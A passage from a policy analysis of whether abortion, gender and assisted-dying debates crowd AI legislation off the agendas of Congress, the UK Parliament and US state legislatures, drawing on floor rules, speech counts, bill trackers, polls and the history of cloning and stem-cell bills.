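| Floor scheduling | Majority party leaders decide, and in the House they work through the Rules Committee. | The government decides in the Commons, apart from days set aside for others. |
| Amendments | The Rules Committee usually decides which ones the House considers. Senators have more freedom to offer them. | The Speaker selects amendments in the Commons. In the Lords, any member can bring one to debate. |
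| Second chamber | Its own leaders decide whether to take the bill up. | The Lords debate bills without a binding timetable. |
| End of session | Unfinished bills die when a two-year Congress ends. | Unfinished bills die when the session ends, unless Parliament carries over a government bill. |

For most major bills, the House Rules Committee writes a "special rule" that sets how long members can debate and which amendments they can offer. The rule can also include a self-executing provision, which changes the text of the bill without a separate vote. Party leaders could therefore rewrite an AI bill just before the vote, even if a committee had spent a year on it.

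Congressional committees have less control over legislation than they used to. The political scientist Scott Adler told a House panel on modernizing Congress that committees were reporting a smaller proportion of the bills that became law. In that testimony, *Enhancing Committee Productivity through Consensus Building* (2021), he warned that members who do not expect their knowledge of a policy to bring results will put their energy into other things. This could be a particular problem for AI, which takes a long time to learn about.

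Adler and Jeremy Gelman proposed giving each standing committee one guaranteed chance a year to bring a major bill to the floor. The House could consider that bill even if the Rules Committee declined to write a special rule for it. The guarantee would cover only bills that authorize a major program, so it might help a bill to fund an AI testing institute but not one that only banned a dangerous practice.

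### Required and discretionary business

Party leaders do not have a free choice of subjects either. Jack Walker, a political scientist, examined how the Senate chooses problems to work on in *Setting the Agenda in the U.S. Senate* (1977). Walker argued that senators "exercise little discretion over the scheduling of items for debate" because the Constitution or the running of the government requires most of what they do. He arranged the Senate's business along a spectrum from required to chosen:

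- Periodically recurring problems come back on a schedule, such as annual spending bills.
- Sporadically recurring problems come back at less regular intervals.
- Crises and pressing problems are ones that senators feel they cannot ignore.
- Chosen problems are the small remainder, which active senators pick from many possibilities.

Walker's cases were traffic safety, coal mine safety and workplace safety. For each, he compared death rates with the amount of technical research and the space the *New York Times* gave the subject. Laws on the dangers of a technology have therefore reached the Senate floor before, and Walker treated those dangers as problems that senators chose to take up.

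Adler and Wilkerson (2013), in *Congress and the Politics of Problem Solving*, developed Walker's idea using records of more than 400,000 bills introduced since 1947. They call an issue compulsory when Congress is under heavy pressure to act, usually because a law is about to expire or because of a prominent event such as a terrorist attack or a large oil spill. Other issues are discretionary. Members can introduce bills on any subject, but compulsory issues made up a larger share of the agenda at each successive stage of the process, so the bills that reach the floor are disproportionately about them.

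Congress also passes fewer laws than it once did, and they are longer. Adler and Wilkerson count about 750 laws per two-year term in the 1940s and 1950s and about 450 in the 1990s and 2000s. Their total length rose from around 2,600 pages per term to well over 6,000, so the average law grew from about 3.5 pages to at least 13. A sponsor thus has fewer bills to attach an AI provision to, but each has more room.

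In their 2013 chapter *Agenda Setting in a Problem-Solving Legislature*, Adler and Wilkerson say that attention to compulsory issues "supplants opportunities to take up other matters." AI bills may therefore lose floor time mainly to the budget. Abortion bills and AI bills are usually both discretionary, so they compete for the time that remains.

The time left after required business could be small enough for a short fight to matter. Suppose, for illustration, that required business took 130 of the House's 169 days in 2025, leaving 39. A five-day fight over transgender athletes would take only 3 percent of the year but 13 percent of the discretionary time. An ordinary spending dispute that ran ten days over would take 26 percent of the discretionary time, twice as much as the culture-war fight.

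Either issue can also stop being optional. If an AI system caused a disaster, members would probably feel they had to respond, and an AI bill could then displace a planned vote on abortion. A court ruling could create the same pressure to act on abortion. Morality issues can also come up every year in bills that legislatures have to pass, as limits on embryo research do in spending bills.

Congress can make an issue compulsory in advance by giving a law an expiry date. If lawmakers don't renew a temporary law, they may be left with no policy at all, whereas a permanent law stays in force without further action. Adler and Wilkerson argue that Congress often writes temporary laws to make sure members return to a subject. An AI law that expired after three years would give Congress a deadline for revisiting the subject, which a new AI bill does not.

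They also found that expiring laws and public concern predicted policy change better than shifts in lawmakers' preferences or party control did. They give the example of 2003, when a Republican Congress greatly expanded Medicare, the federal health program for older people, to cover prescription drugs. Pollsters had told Republican leaders that the party's chances in the next election depended on dealing with drug costs. The party's preferences affected the details, including a ban on the government negotiating prices, but do not explain why a Republican Congress took up the subject.

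The distinction has since become less firm. In 2021, Adler told the House panel that more and more federal agencies and programs were operating under expired authorizations. If a program can carry on after its authorization lapses, renewing it is not really compulsory. Congress might have more discretionary time than Walker's account implies, although party leaders could fill it with whatever they preferred. The annual defense policy bill is an exception, since by 2021 Congress had passed one every year for 60 years.

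### Why some debates take longer than others

The number of votes on a subject is a poor measure of how much time legislators spend on it. In the House, party leaders can get through a symbolic vote very quickly. One special rule in 2026 covered three bills and a resolution condemning people who defraud the government, according to a list from the House Rules Committee's Democrats. Another covered a resolution commemorating the first anniversary of a tax law.

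A nonbinding resolution changes no law. Members vote on it to make a statement or to force the other party to take a position, so people in Congress call it a messaging vote. The debate might take an hour. The House could hold ten messaging votes on gender in a year, get a great deal of press coverage, and use less floor time than it would for one complicated bill.

A bill on a matter of conscience can take weeks. British parties usually let their members vote as they wish on such bills, so party managers cannot count on a result or trade concessions for votes. Opponents who believe a bill would lead to wrongful deaths have little reason to stop talking after winning a few changes. If the rules do not limit debate, they may be able to defeat the bill by delaying it, even without a majority.

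### The assisted dying bill

The assisted dying bill, the Terminally Ill Adults (End of Life) Bill, took much more time at some stages than at others. A chamber debates a bill's principle at second reading, considers amendments as a whole chamber at report stage, and holds its final vote at third reading.

| Date | Stage | Time in the chamber |
|---|---|---|
| 29 November 2024 | Commons second reading | One Friday |
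| 16 May, 13 June and 20 June 2025 | Commons report stage and third reading | Three Fridays |
| 12 and 19 September 2025 | Lords second reading | Two days |
| From 14 November 2025 | Lords committee stage | 14 days, not completed |
| 11 September 2026 | Commons second reading of the reintroduced bill | Five hours |

The Institute for Government gives the dates up to the Lords committee stage and describes the three-day report stage as very unusual. The figure of five hours in September 2026 comes from Evangelicals Now's *MPs vote against assisted suicide bill*.

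The Commons spent four Fridays on the first version of the bill, or about 20 hours at five hours a Friday. That was less than a normal week's sitting, but few Fridays were available for backbenchers' bills.

The Lords had no such limit, and nothing forced them to finish before the session ended. Finishing the 1,200 or more amendments in 14 days would have meant handling about 86 a day, though members debate amendments in groups, which makes the task less difficult than it sounds.

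Supporters then considered using the Parliament Acts, which let the Commons overrule the Lords if it passes the same bill in two successive sessions. Parliament had used them only four times since 1990, and never for a private member's bill. Lauren Edwards introduced the new version of the bill on 17 June 2026, Bone (2026) reported in *Assisted dying bill defeated in House of Commons*. MPs voted the bill down at second reading, which ended the plan.

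Parliament returned to the previous winter's subject in September 2026, but this time spent only five hours on it. The first bill took much longer because it had enough support to pass the Commons and reach the Lords, where its opponents could keep debating it. A morality bill that fails its first vote will rarely take up enough time to displace other business.

### The postponed AI bill

In its 2024 election manifesto, Labour promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models." After winning, it said only that it would seek to establish appropriate legislation, in its first King's Speech, the annual statement of the government's planned laws. The next speech, on 13 May 2026, did not mention an AI bill, according to *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill* (Jones, 2026).

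The British government originally planned a short bill requiring companies to submit large language models, the type of AI behind ChatGPT, to a government institute for testing. By early 2025 ministers had put it off until at least the summer because they feared a backlash from the new Trump administration, according to Computing's *Government delays new AI Bill for six months*. One Labour source said there were still "no hard proposals," while another said that a bill had been ready before Christmas but that ministers feared it would make Britain less attractive to AI companies.

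TechMarketView (2025) reported in June that ministers had dropped the short bill for a broader one, largely because of fierce opposition to their proposals on AI and copyright. According to Tech Monitor, the new bill would cover both safety and copyright and would not be ready before the next King's Speech.

### Whether one bill delayed the other

A direct connection between the two bills' difficulties is unlikely, although they occurred during the same period. TechMarketView reported the AI bill's longer delay on 9 June 2025, eleven days before the assisted dying bill left the Commons and five months before the Lords began going through its amendments. Ministers might have expected a long fight in the Lords and planned around it, but none of the reports about the AI bill gives that as a reason for the delay.

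The bills also used mostly separate time in the Commons but overlapped more in the Lords, where the same members and staff would have had to deal with both.

The government could have made assisted dying compete much more directly with AI for parliamentary time by introducing its own bill. The Institute for Government notes that recent governments did this for civil partnerships and same-sex marriage, while letting MPs vote freely. The Cabinet's division over assisted dying made that difficult. A government bill would have used government time, and an AI bill might have had to wait.

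The May 2026 King's Speech is another reason to doubt that assisted dying was the cause. The first version of the assisted dying bill had fallen by then, and the government announced 37 bills. In recent history, only Tony Blair's government in 2005 (50 bills), Boris Johnson's in 2022 (38) and Labour in 2024 (40) had announced more.

The Institute for Government's *Ten things we learned from the King's Speech 2026* (2026) counts seven bills carried over from the previous session and three draft bills among the 37 bills in the speech. Ministers therefore had room for 27 new bills and did not use any of them for AI.

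One of the 27 was an immigration and asylum bill, which was at least as divisive as assisted dying. Unlike assisted dying, it would use days set aside for government business, as would large bills on policing, schools and the health service. If another issue did take the AI bill's place in 2026, it is more likely to have been one of these than assisted dying, although there is no direct evidence that any of them did.

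MPs rejected the second assisted dying bill that September, and ministers still did not introduce an AI bill. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill," and argued that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) quotes a lawyer who thought this overstated the law, since a developer who trains a model on unlicensed material risks a lawsuit but not a ban.

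Andy Burnham, who had replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister, gave a different reason in November. He wanted countries to agree on common principles before Britain passed its own law, and the government had set no timetable for a bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). In December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, said a British AI law could cut the country off from the newest models, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*. None of the three blamed a lack of parliamentary time, which would have been an easy excuse, though politicians do not always give their real reasons.

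Parliament did spend time on AI during these months. In November the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) found that the government lacked some powers, including a legal right to examine AI models. Burnham also set up a Cabinet committee on AI and planned to put it at the top of the agenda for Britain's G20 presidency, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The government was giving AI more attention, but the bill it had promised remained unwritten or unpublished.

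Ministers also sought new powers without a separate AI bill. In October they proposed adding a clause to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let them inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems, Smith (2026) reported in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*. Parliament had already carried that bill over from the previous session. Burnham acknowledged that it did not deal with all the problems AI raises, but the clause needed much less time than a new bill would have.

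The assisted dying debate may still have reduced attention to AI indirectly. A member of the Lords who spent the winter on assisted dying had less time to press ministers about AI, and journalists who covered one subject were not covering the other. But the failure of two bills to become law in the same two years is not nearly enough evidence that assisted dying displaced AI.

### What evidence would show displacement

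The most convincing evidence would be a record of a decision to give time meant for AI to assisted dying. For example, ministers might have given up the date set for a finished AI bill's first debate because assisted dying had overrun. Such a decision could be recorded in the minutes of the meetings at which ministers choose bills for the King's Speech, or in a Lords timetable in which an extra day on assisted dying replaced a debate on AI.

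Without such records, researchers could compare many AI bills that were ready for debate and had similar support, some from sessions with a long fight over a morality issue and some from sessions without one. If the first group took longer to reach debate, researchers would also need to check whether bills on unrelated subjects, such as fisheries, were delayed too. A delay to every bill would suggest that the fight used up general floor time. If only the AI bills were delayed, the cause might be that the same members worked on both AI and the morality issue.

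Researchers would also have to follow the bills long enough to distinguish a delay from a defeat. Displacement has little effect on an AI bill that loses a week in March and passes in April, but losing that week could prevent the bill from passing if the session ended in March.

### Short sessions in the American states

Many state legislatures meet for only a few months of the year, and some also set deadlines within the session. In Wyoming, a record number of House bills died in the fifth week of one session because they missed the deadline for a first vote on the floor, according to the News Letter Journal's *Heaps of dead House bills raise red flags*. The majority floor leader decides which bills the House debates after they leave committee, and lawmakers disagreed about whether the number of dead bills reflected badly on the leadership.

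Suppose a state house has 40 hours left before such a deadline and 30 bills that need an hour each. An eight-hour debate on abortion would not displace any of them, because the house has ten hours to spare. A 14-hour debate would leave time for only 26 bills, and the floor leader would choose which four to drop. Whether an AI bill was among them would depend on how much the leader wanted it.

When a bill misses a deadline, the cause may be a political decision rather than a lack of time. In April 2024 the Connecticut Senate passed Senate Bill 2, which would have regulated AI systems used in important decisions about people, such as hiring. The bill died when the session ended on May 8 without a House vote. Governor Ned Lamont had threatened to veto it, so House leaders had a reason not to call a vote even if they had time for one.

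## How much attention AI receives

Testing for displacement requires measuring attention, and the usual measures give very different impressions of how much AI receives. Fewer than 2% of parliamentary speeches touch on AI, and about 1% of Americans name technology as the country's most important problem, but American state legislators introduced about 1,200 bills on AI in 2025.

### Speeches in 33 parliaments

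Members of a parliament usually speak one at a time, so a count of speeches shows how a chamber divides its time better than most measures do. In *Meeting the Coming Wave*, Chueri and Törnberg (2026) collected 1,514,950 speeches given between January 2023 and April 2026 in 33 national parliaments, including those of the United States, Britain, India, Brazil and Japan. They covered debates of the full lower house, or of the single chamber in countries with only one, and left out procedural remarks. The data therefore omit committee work. Each speech counts equally, whether it lasts a minute or an hour.

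Chueri and Törnberg began with a dictionary search in many languages for terms about AI, automation and related technologies. They made the search broad because they could remove irrelevant speeches later but could not recover any it missed. It returned 19,411 speeches, or 1.3 percent of the total.

They then used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, a language model, to pick out the speeches that connected AI to work. That left 5,317, of which 3,076 made the connection directly, for example by mentioning jobs, wages or surveillance of employees. The model also labeled whether each speaker described AI as a threat or an opportunity for workers, and what the speaker wanted done. They did not tell the model the speaker's party.

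To check the model, a human coder labeled 538 speeches without its help. Their labels matched 97.8 percent of the time on whether a speech was about AI and work. The coder also selected 96.9 percent of the speeches the model selected, and the model found 95.7 percent of those the coder selected. Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.947. On 190 speeches chosen for their difficulty, a second coder's labels matched the model's 85.8 percent of the time, with a kappa of 0.679.

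The dictionary search matched 1.06 percent of speeches in 2023 and 1.70 percent in the first four months of 2026. The human check does not cover these figures. Some matches may be about factory robots or mention AI only in passing, so the true share of speeches about AI is probably lower. The increase is more reliable than either percentage because the search was equally broad in every year.

Much of the increase was about jobs. The proportion of matched speeches that concerned work rose from 18.0 to 33.8 percent. Multiplying the figures gives the share of all speeches:

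| Share of all speeches | 2023 | January to April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI and work | 0.19% | 0.57% |
| AI without a connection to work | 0.87% | 1.13% |
| All AI and automation | 1.06% | 1.70% |

About 60 percent of the growth came from speeches about AI and work. Most speeches about AI safety or AI welfare would fall in the middle row, along with speeches about AI weapons, AI in policing and other topics unrelated to jobs. Parliaments therefore spent very little of their debate on AI safety or AI welfare.

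### How parties talk about AI and work

Chueri and Törnberg sorted parties into seven families, such as conservatives, greens and the radical left. They estimated the probability, p, that a speech from a given party would be about AI and work:

log(p / (1 − p)) = baseline + year + party family + country + party

The left side is the logarithm of the odds, and each term on the right raises or lowers those odds. The country term matters because AI came up most in Taiwan and Singapore. Without it, a party family could seem especially interested in AI just because it has many members there.

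Party families differed little in how often they discussed AI and work. Liberals discussed the topic most and greens and the radical left least, but the uncertainty ranges overlapped substantially. The families differed much more in how they described the topic.

| Party family | Speeches describing a threat | Speeches describing an opportunity | Most common response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radical left | About 90% | Less than a third | Regulate or restrict AI |
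| Greens | More than opportunity | Less than threat | Evenly split between regulation and support for adoption |
| Social democrats | About as many as opportunity | About as many as threat | Support adoption and investment |
| Liberals, Christian democrats, conservatives and the radical right | About a third | 80 to 86% | Support adoption and investment |

A speech could describe AI as both a threat and an opportunity, so the percentages can add up to more than 100. The radical right's position is surprising because earlier research found that workers whose jobs are exposed to automation are more likely to vote for radical-right parties. Chueri and Törnberg suggest that these parties fit AI into their existing arguments about national strength and falling behind other countries.

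Across all party families, support for adoption and investment made up 55.2 percent of the responses speakers proposed. Regulation accounted for 21.8 percent, training for 20.6 percent, and compensation for workers who lose out for only 2.3 percent. Parties in government were somewhat more likely than opposition parties to call AI an opportunity. The largest topic in speeches favoring regulation, at 36.1 percent, was copyright and the protection of creative work and the media, rather than dangerous systems.

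All of these positions concern AI and work. A conservative who wants companies to adopt AI faster might also want strict limits on models that could help someone build a weapon, so the results don't show where parties stand on AI safety or AI welfare.

Chueri and Törnberg also did not compare AI with abortion or gender. Researchers could use the same collection of speeches to test whether AI speeches become rarer in weeks when a parliament debates abortion. They would need to account for the fact that shares of speeches, like shares of poll answers, must add up to 100 percent.

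### Hearings

A hearing is a committee meeting at which members question witnesses. A count of hearings shows which subjects committees want to study, but it is weak evidence that one subject displaces another, because committees can meet at the same time. The count also depends on how researchers classify each hearing. If members at a hearing on electricity prices spend an hour on AI data centers, one researcher might classify it under energy and another under AI.

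### AI bills in the American states

State legislators introduce far more AI bills than they did in 2023, though the totals depend on the definition of an AI bill. MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation* counts any bill that addresses AI. IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* (2026) cites a count by the National Conference of State Legislatures that is limited to bills focused on the private sector.

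| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All AI-related bills (MultiState) | Under 200 | Over 600 | 1,200 |
| Private-sector AI bills (IAPP) | 86 | Not given | 589 |

By both counts, the number of bills grew at least sixfold in two years, but the broader definition gives a 2025 total twice as large. If 100 of those bills had become law, the enactment rate would be 8 percent by the broader count and 17 percent by the narrower one.

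Legislators kept introducing AI bills in 2026. LexisNexis' *States Continue to Focus on AI Early in 2026* (2026) counted more than 150 in 19 states by January 13, including 26 in Missouri and 14 in Florida. By February 1, legislators had introduced at least 240, according to an estimate cited by IAPP, and many bills from 2025 were still pending. By midyear, 29 states had enacted AI laws, according to Tech Policy Press' *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026).

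Legislative calendars make it harder to compare years. Most states have two-year sessions that begin in odd-numbered years, so a bill from 2025 can become law in 2026. Texas, Montana, Nevada and North Dakota normally meet only in odd-numbered years, which may explain part of the growth between 2024 and 2025.

### How many AI bills become law

An enactment rate is the number of bills that become law divided by the number introduced. MultiState's figures allow a rough calculation for 2024, when states enacted nearly 100 AI bills. Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) reports that 34 states considered close to 100 bills on chatbots, the most active category in 2026, and that at least a dozen became law. CAID, which maintains a tracker of state AI legislation, counts more than 108 AI-related bills in Colorado since 2021 and 13 "core" AI laws.

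| | Introduced | Enacted | Approximate rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| State AI bills, 2024 | Over 600 | Nearly 100 | 16% |
| State chatbot bills, 2026 | Close to 100 | At least 12 | 12% |
| Colorado AI bills, 2021 to early 2026 | Over 108 | 13 core laws | 12% |
| All bills in Congress, 2025 | 10,488 | 69 | 0.7% |

The rate for Congress is low partly because its bills still had another year to pass. States also pass a much larger share of their bills than Congress does on every subject, so the table is not evidence that AI bills are unusually popular. It does suggest that an AI bill has a realistic chance of passing in a state legislature, even in years when it is also fighting about abortion or gender.

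### Comparing AI bills with abortion and gender bills

Advocacy groups and research institutes also track state bills on abortion and transgender people. Comparing one of their totals with MultiState's 1,200 would be misleading unless both totals covered the same sessions and used similar rules for which bills to count. For example, a tracker might list only bills that restrict abortion, not those that protect access, while a count of AI-related bills can include bills that limit AI companies, subsidize them or set up commissions to study them.

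Some bills belong in both totals. A ban on chatbots discussing gender transition with children, for example, would be both an AI bill and a gender bill. Adding the totals together would count it twice. Such a bill would also show that the two issues don't always compete for attention, because one can become attached to the other.

Even a careful count of bills can exaggerate attention. Advocacy groups often give the same draft to legislators in several states, and many bills have a matching version in the other chamber. If 60 of 100 chatbot bills were copies of five drafts and the other 40 were original, there would be only 45 different proposals. A two-page bill to set up a task force also counts as much as a long bill on hiring software that takes a committee months to write.

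Other bills, like the House's messaging votes, are meant mainly to make a statement. A legislator can introduce one, issue a press release and never ask for a hearing. Introducing a bill takes even less floor time than a messaging vote, so a rise in abortion or gender bills would not by itself show that legislators had less time for AI bills.

If AI bills and gender bills both increase, legislators are evidently not giving up one kind to introduce the other. The two could compete directly in states that limit how many bills each member may introduce. In other states, both can increase without conflict until they compete for floor time.

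Growth in both categories could hide displacement. Suppose a legislature has 20 AI bills and 20 gender bills in one session and passes three of each. In the next session it has 40 of each but only enough floor time to pass six, and it passes one AI bill and five gender bills. The number of AI bills doubled, but their enactment rate fell from 15 percent to 2.5 percent. That fall would be a reason to suspect displacement, although a governor's veto threat or badly written AI bills could also cause it. Both categories could also gain time at the expense of a third, such as transportation.

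### What the public calls most important

Gallup asks Americans to name the country's most important problem in their own words, then sorts the answers into categories. In September 2026, 30 percent named the government or poor leadership, 13 percent named inflation and 10 percent named immigration, according to Gallup's *Most Important Problem*. Abortion and LGBTQ rights each got 1 percent, as did "advancement of computers/technology," the category closest to AI.

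Other pollsters asked different questions that year. Navigator Research (2026), a progressive polling project, included AI in a list of issues. For *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center*, Daniller, Cerda and colleagues (2026) asked registered voters to name the one issue they most wanted congressional candidates to discuss. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reported on an October AP-NORC poll that asked people which issues were among the most important to their votes.

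| Poll | Prices | Immigration | Abortion | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, September, open question | 13% | 10% | 1% | 1% (all technology) |
| Navigator Research, May, list of issues | 16% | 7% | 1% | 1% |
| Daniller and colleagues, July, open question | 15% | 7% | Under 4% | Under 4% |
| AP-NORC, October, several issues allowed (EconoTimes) | 84% | Not given | Not given | 35% |

Abortion and AI are too close in these polls to rank. In a survey of 1,000 people, 1 percent is ten people, so either issue could have come out ahead if a few people had answered differently.

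Abortion and gender probably did not keep AI off the public agenda in 2026. If everyone who named abortion or LGBTQ rights in Gallup's September poll had named AI instead, AI would have reached only about 3 percent. Immigration, inflation and dissatisfaction with the government drew far more attention. Saad (2026), in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*, likewise found that the economy, health care and the Iran war were voters' top priorities that October.

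A recent fall in attention to abortion supports the same conclusion. In December 2025, pollsters asked 1,146 adults to name up to five problems for the government to work on in the coming year. AP-NORC's *2026* reports that only 4 percent mentioned abortion or women's rights, down from 16 percent a year earlier. Over the same period, mentions of personal finances rose from 31 to 43 percent and of health care from 33 to 41 percent. If abortion had been crowding out AI, AI should have had room to rise in 2025. Blue Rose Research (2026), a Democratic polling firm, found that AI did grow in importance to voters that year, by more than any other issue it tracked, but still ranked 29th of 39 in January 2026.

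### Why people worry about AI but rarely name it

Many Americans worry about AI but never mention it when pollsters ask them to name the top problem. In the Blue Rose survey, 57 percent said AI was moving too fast, and 69 percent expected AI more intelligent than humans to be mostly harmful. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll reported by EconoTimes, 91 percent considered guardrails on AI important, and 86 percent supported independent safety standards even if they slowed development.

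The simplest explanation is that rating an issue differs from ranking it. If 100 voters all rate the importance of AI at 8 out of 10 and the importance of prices at 9, all of them would tell a pollster that AI matters, but none would name it as the single most important problem. AI can therefore get 35 percent in one poll and 1 percent in another without anyone changing their opinion.

Gallup's question also asks about the problem facing the country "today" (Gallup 2026), while much of the worry about AI concerns the future. Some of that worry is probably counted under other categories. Someone afraid of losing a job to AI may answer "jobs," and someone angry that a data center has raised the electric bill may answer "the cost of living." Saad found that 27 percent of workers worried that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven points in a year (*More U.S. Workers Fear Losing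 Their Jobs to Technology*, 2026). Over those months, unemployment and jobs never got more than 3 percent in Gallup's monthly table for 2026, so this explains at most a small part of the gap.

Voters may also doubt that an election can do much about AI. Daniller and colleagues asked people which party they agreed with on 12 issues. On AI, 51 percent said neither, the highest share for any issue, compared with 24 percent on abortion. A voter who sees no difference between the candidates on AI has little reason to want them to discuss it.

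Concern about AI seems to affect votes more when it is about something local. According to EconoTimes, 72 percent of people in the Quinnipiac poll opposed an AI data center in their community, and Gallup found that 30 percent of registered voters considered data-center construction extremely important to their vote for Congress. For the situation in Iran, where the United States was at war, the figure was 47 percent.

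Congressional offices have noticed that few voters put AI first. When Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked senior staffers to choose the three issues that would matter most to voters in the midterms, 93 percent chose inflation, 18 percent immigration and 6 percent AI or data centers. A member whose staff expects AI to decide few votes has little reason to press party leaders for floor time. State legislators answer to largely the same voters and still passed dozens of AI laws, so low salience does not prevent legislation where a bill can advance without a national campaign.

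## How cloning, stem cells and genetic testing were legislated

Between 1995 and 2008, Congress dealt with four disputes over new biology, and each ended differently. It never passed a ban on human cloning. It voted twice to expand federal funding for embryonic stem cell research, but President George W. Bush vetoed both bills. It limited federal research on embryos through a rider that it has renewed every year since 1996. It voted almost unanimously to outlaw genetic discrimination, 13 years after the first such bill.

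### Human cloning

In February 1997, scientists in Scotland announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly. They had replaced the nucleus of a sheep's egg with the nucleus of an adult sheep's cell. It took 277 embryos made this way to produce one lamb, according to Johnson and Williams's *Human Cloning* (2006), a Congressional Research Service report.

A cloned human embryo could have two uses. In reproductive cloning, a doctor would place it in a womb to start a pregnancy. In research cloning, also called therapeutic cloning, a scientist would take stem cells from the embryo, which destroys it. Researchers hoped to grow these cells into tissue that matched a patient's DNA, so that the patient's immune system would not reject it.

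Most members of Congress opposed reproductive cloning, but they disagreed about research cloning. Members introduced twelve cloning bills in 2001 and 2002, according to the National Institutes of Health's *Legislative Updates*. All twelve would have banned reproductive cloning, and five would also have banned research cloning.

The House twice rejected a ban on reproductive cloning alone and then passed a broader ban that also covered cloning for research. The counts below come from NIH, Relias Media's *Congress shuts door on cloning, but don't lock it just yet*, and *Failure to Pass Federal Cloning legislation, 1997-2003* by the Center for Genetics and Society, which campaigns for limits on human genetic technologies.

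| Date | Chamber | Question | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 1998 | Senate | End debate on a broad ban | 42–54, failed |
| July 31, 2001 | House | Allow research cloning | 178–249, failed |
| July 31, 2001 | House | Pass the broad ban | 265–162, passed |
| February 27, 2003 | House | Ban only reproductive cloning | 174–231, failed |
| February 27, 2003 | House | Pass the broad ban | 241–155, passed |

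The Senate never voted on passing either kind of ban. Sam Brownback, a Kansas Republican who wanted a broad one, tried to attach it to other legislation. In November 2001 a Massachusetts company, Advanced Cell Technology, announced that it had cloned human embryos, though none had grown enough to produce stem cells. Brownback responded by proposing a six-month halt to all human cloning as an amendment to a bill on railroad workers' pensions.

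The same amendment would have opened an Arctic wildlife refuge to oil drilling. Rick Santorum, a Pennsylvania Republican, said the combination would help "pick up supporters" of both proposals, according to California Healthline's *Senate Votes To Delay Human Cloning Debate Until January*. But on December 3 senators voted 94 to 1 against forcing a decision, and the majority leader promised a separate cloning bill in the spring.

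That promise came to nothing in June 2002, when, according to NIH, the majority leader offered to take up cloning without amendments and Brownback refused. Brownback then tried to add a ban on patenting cloned embryos to a bill on terrorism insurance, but the Senate voted 65 to 31 to end debate, which ruled out unrelated amendments.

A burst of publicity did not break the deadlock either. In December 2002 Clonaid, a company founded by the leader of a religious sect, claimed without offering proof that it had produced the first cloned baby. The House passed its second cloning ban two months later, and the Senate again did not vote.

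All this took very little floor time. House members debated the 2001 ban for just over three hours, according to the Los Angeles Times' *House Approves Strict Ban on Human Cloning* (2001), and most of the other work happened in committee hearings, so cloning is unlikely to have displaced much other business. Cloning may itself have lost time in the Senate that fall. NIH says that Bush's August 2001 announcement on stem cells "eclipsed" it, but the September 11 attacks, which the NIH account does not mention, are at least as good an explanation.

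### Why a ban most members wanted did not pass

In June 2002 the Senate was split roughly evenly between the two kinds of ban, with about 12 members undecided, according to California Healthline's *Proposed Cloning Bans 'Appear Dead' in Senate, Passage Not Likely Anytime Soon*. Each side therefore had about 44 votes, and even with all 12 undecided members it would have had about 56, short of the 60 needed to end debate.

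Senators could not pass the part they agreed on, because many on each side seem to have preferred no law to the other side's bill.

| | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponents of embryo research | Broad ban | No law | Narrow ban |
| Supporters of research cloning | Narrow ban | No law | Broad ban |

A narrow ban would have let scientists make cloned embryos as long as nobody implanted them. Opponents of abortion saw this as a law requiring the embryos' destruction, and some called it "clone and kill." They also argued that a narrow ban would be impossible to enforce (Congressional Research Service, 2003). Critics of the broad ban said it would hold back medical research and, by barring imports, deny Americans treatments that other countries developed.

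The Center for Genetics and Society says that supporters of abortion rights hesitated to question research cloning because doing so might raise the moral status of embryos. The wording of the bills had tied cloning to abortion. Once a bill defined cloning as making an embryo, legislators had to take a position on embryos to vote against cloning babies.

The table simplifies members' preferences. In the House in 2001, 178 members voted for the narrow ban but only 162 then voted against the broad one. At least 16 supporters of the narrow ban therefore either voted for the broad one or did not vote on it. Some of them may have thought a ban that went too far was better than none.

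Besides the dispute over abortion, industry lobbying and doubts about urgency hindered a cloning law. In 1998 biotechnology companies lobbied hard against the broad ban and, according to the center, made no effort to pass the narrow one they officially supported. Senator Edward Kennedy, a sponsor of the narrow ban, said there was "absolutely no need to act tomorrow" because nobody could yet clone a human. By 2001 few people still made that argument. The industry could also call a new law unnecessary because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) was claiming authority over human cloning. But lobbying and doubts about urgency do not explain why the 2001 vote divided members largely by their views on abortion. Of 221 House Republicans, 200 voted for the broad ban, along with 63 of 210 Democrats.

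The political scientist Christopher Mooney, in *The Public Clash of Private Values* (2001), describes morality policy as a conflict over basic principles, which makes compromise difficult. People who disagree about a tax can settle on a rate in between, but it is harder to find a middle position on whether an embryo has a right to life. Senators looked for a compromise on cloning. Brownback and Mary Landrieu, a Louisiana Democrat, tested support for a temporary ban, and sponsors on the other side considered stricter controls on researchers. In July 2002 the President's Council on Bioethics, whose members Bush had appointed, unanimously backed a permanent ban on reproductive cloning and voted 10 to 7 for a four-year moratorium on research cloning. The Senate adopted neither recommendation.

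State legislatures had more success than Congress. Johnson and Williams report that by April 2006, 13 states had laws in force against reproductive cloning. Six of them also banned research cloning, while California and New Jersey expressly allowed it. A state could adopt either position if one side had enough votes there, but Congress could pass a law only if it satisfied both sides or one side could outvote the other.

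### Embryonic stem cells

Embryonic stem cells can develop into almost any type of cell in the body. Scientists destroy an embryo to obtain them, but the cells can then keep dividing in a laboratory as a stem cell line, which researchers can use for years.

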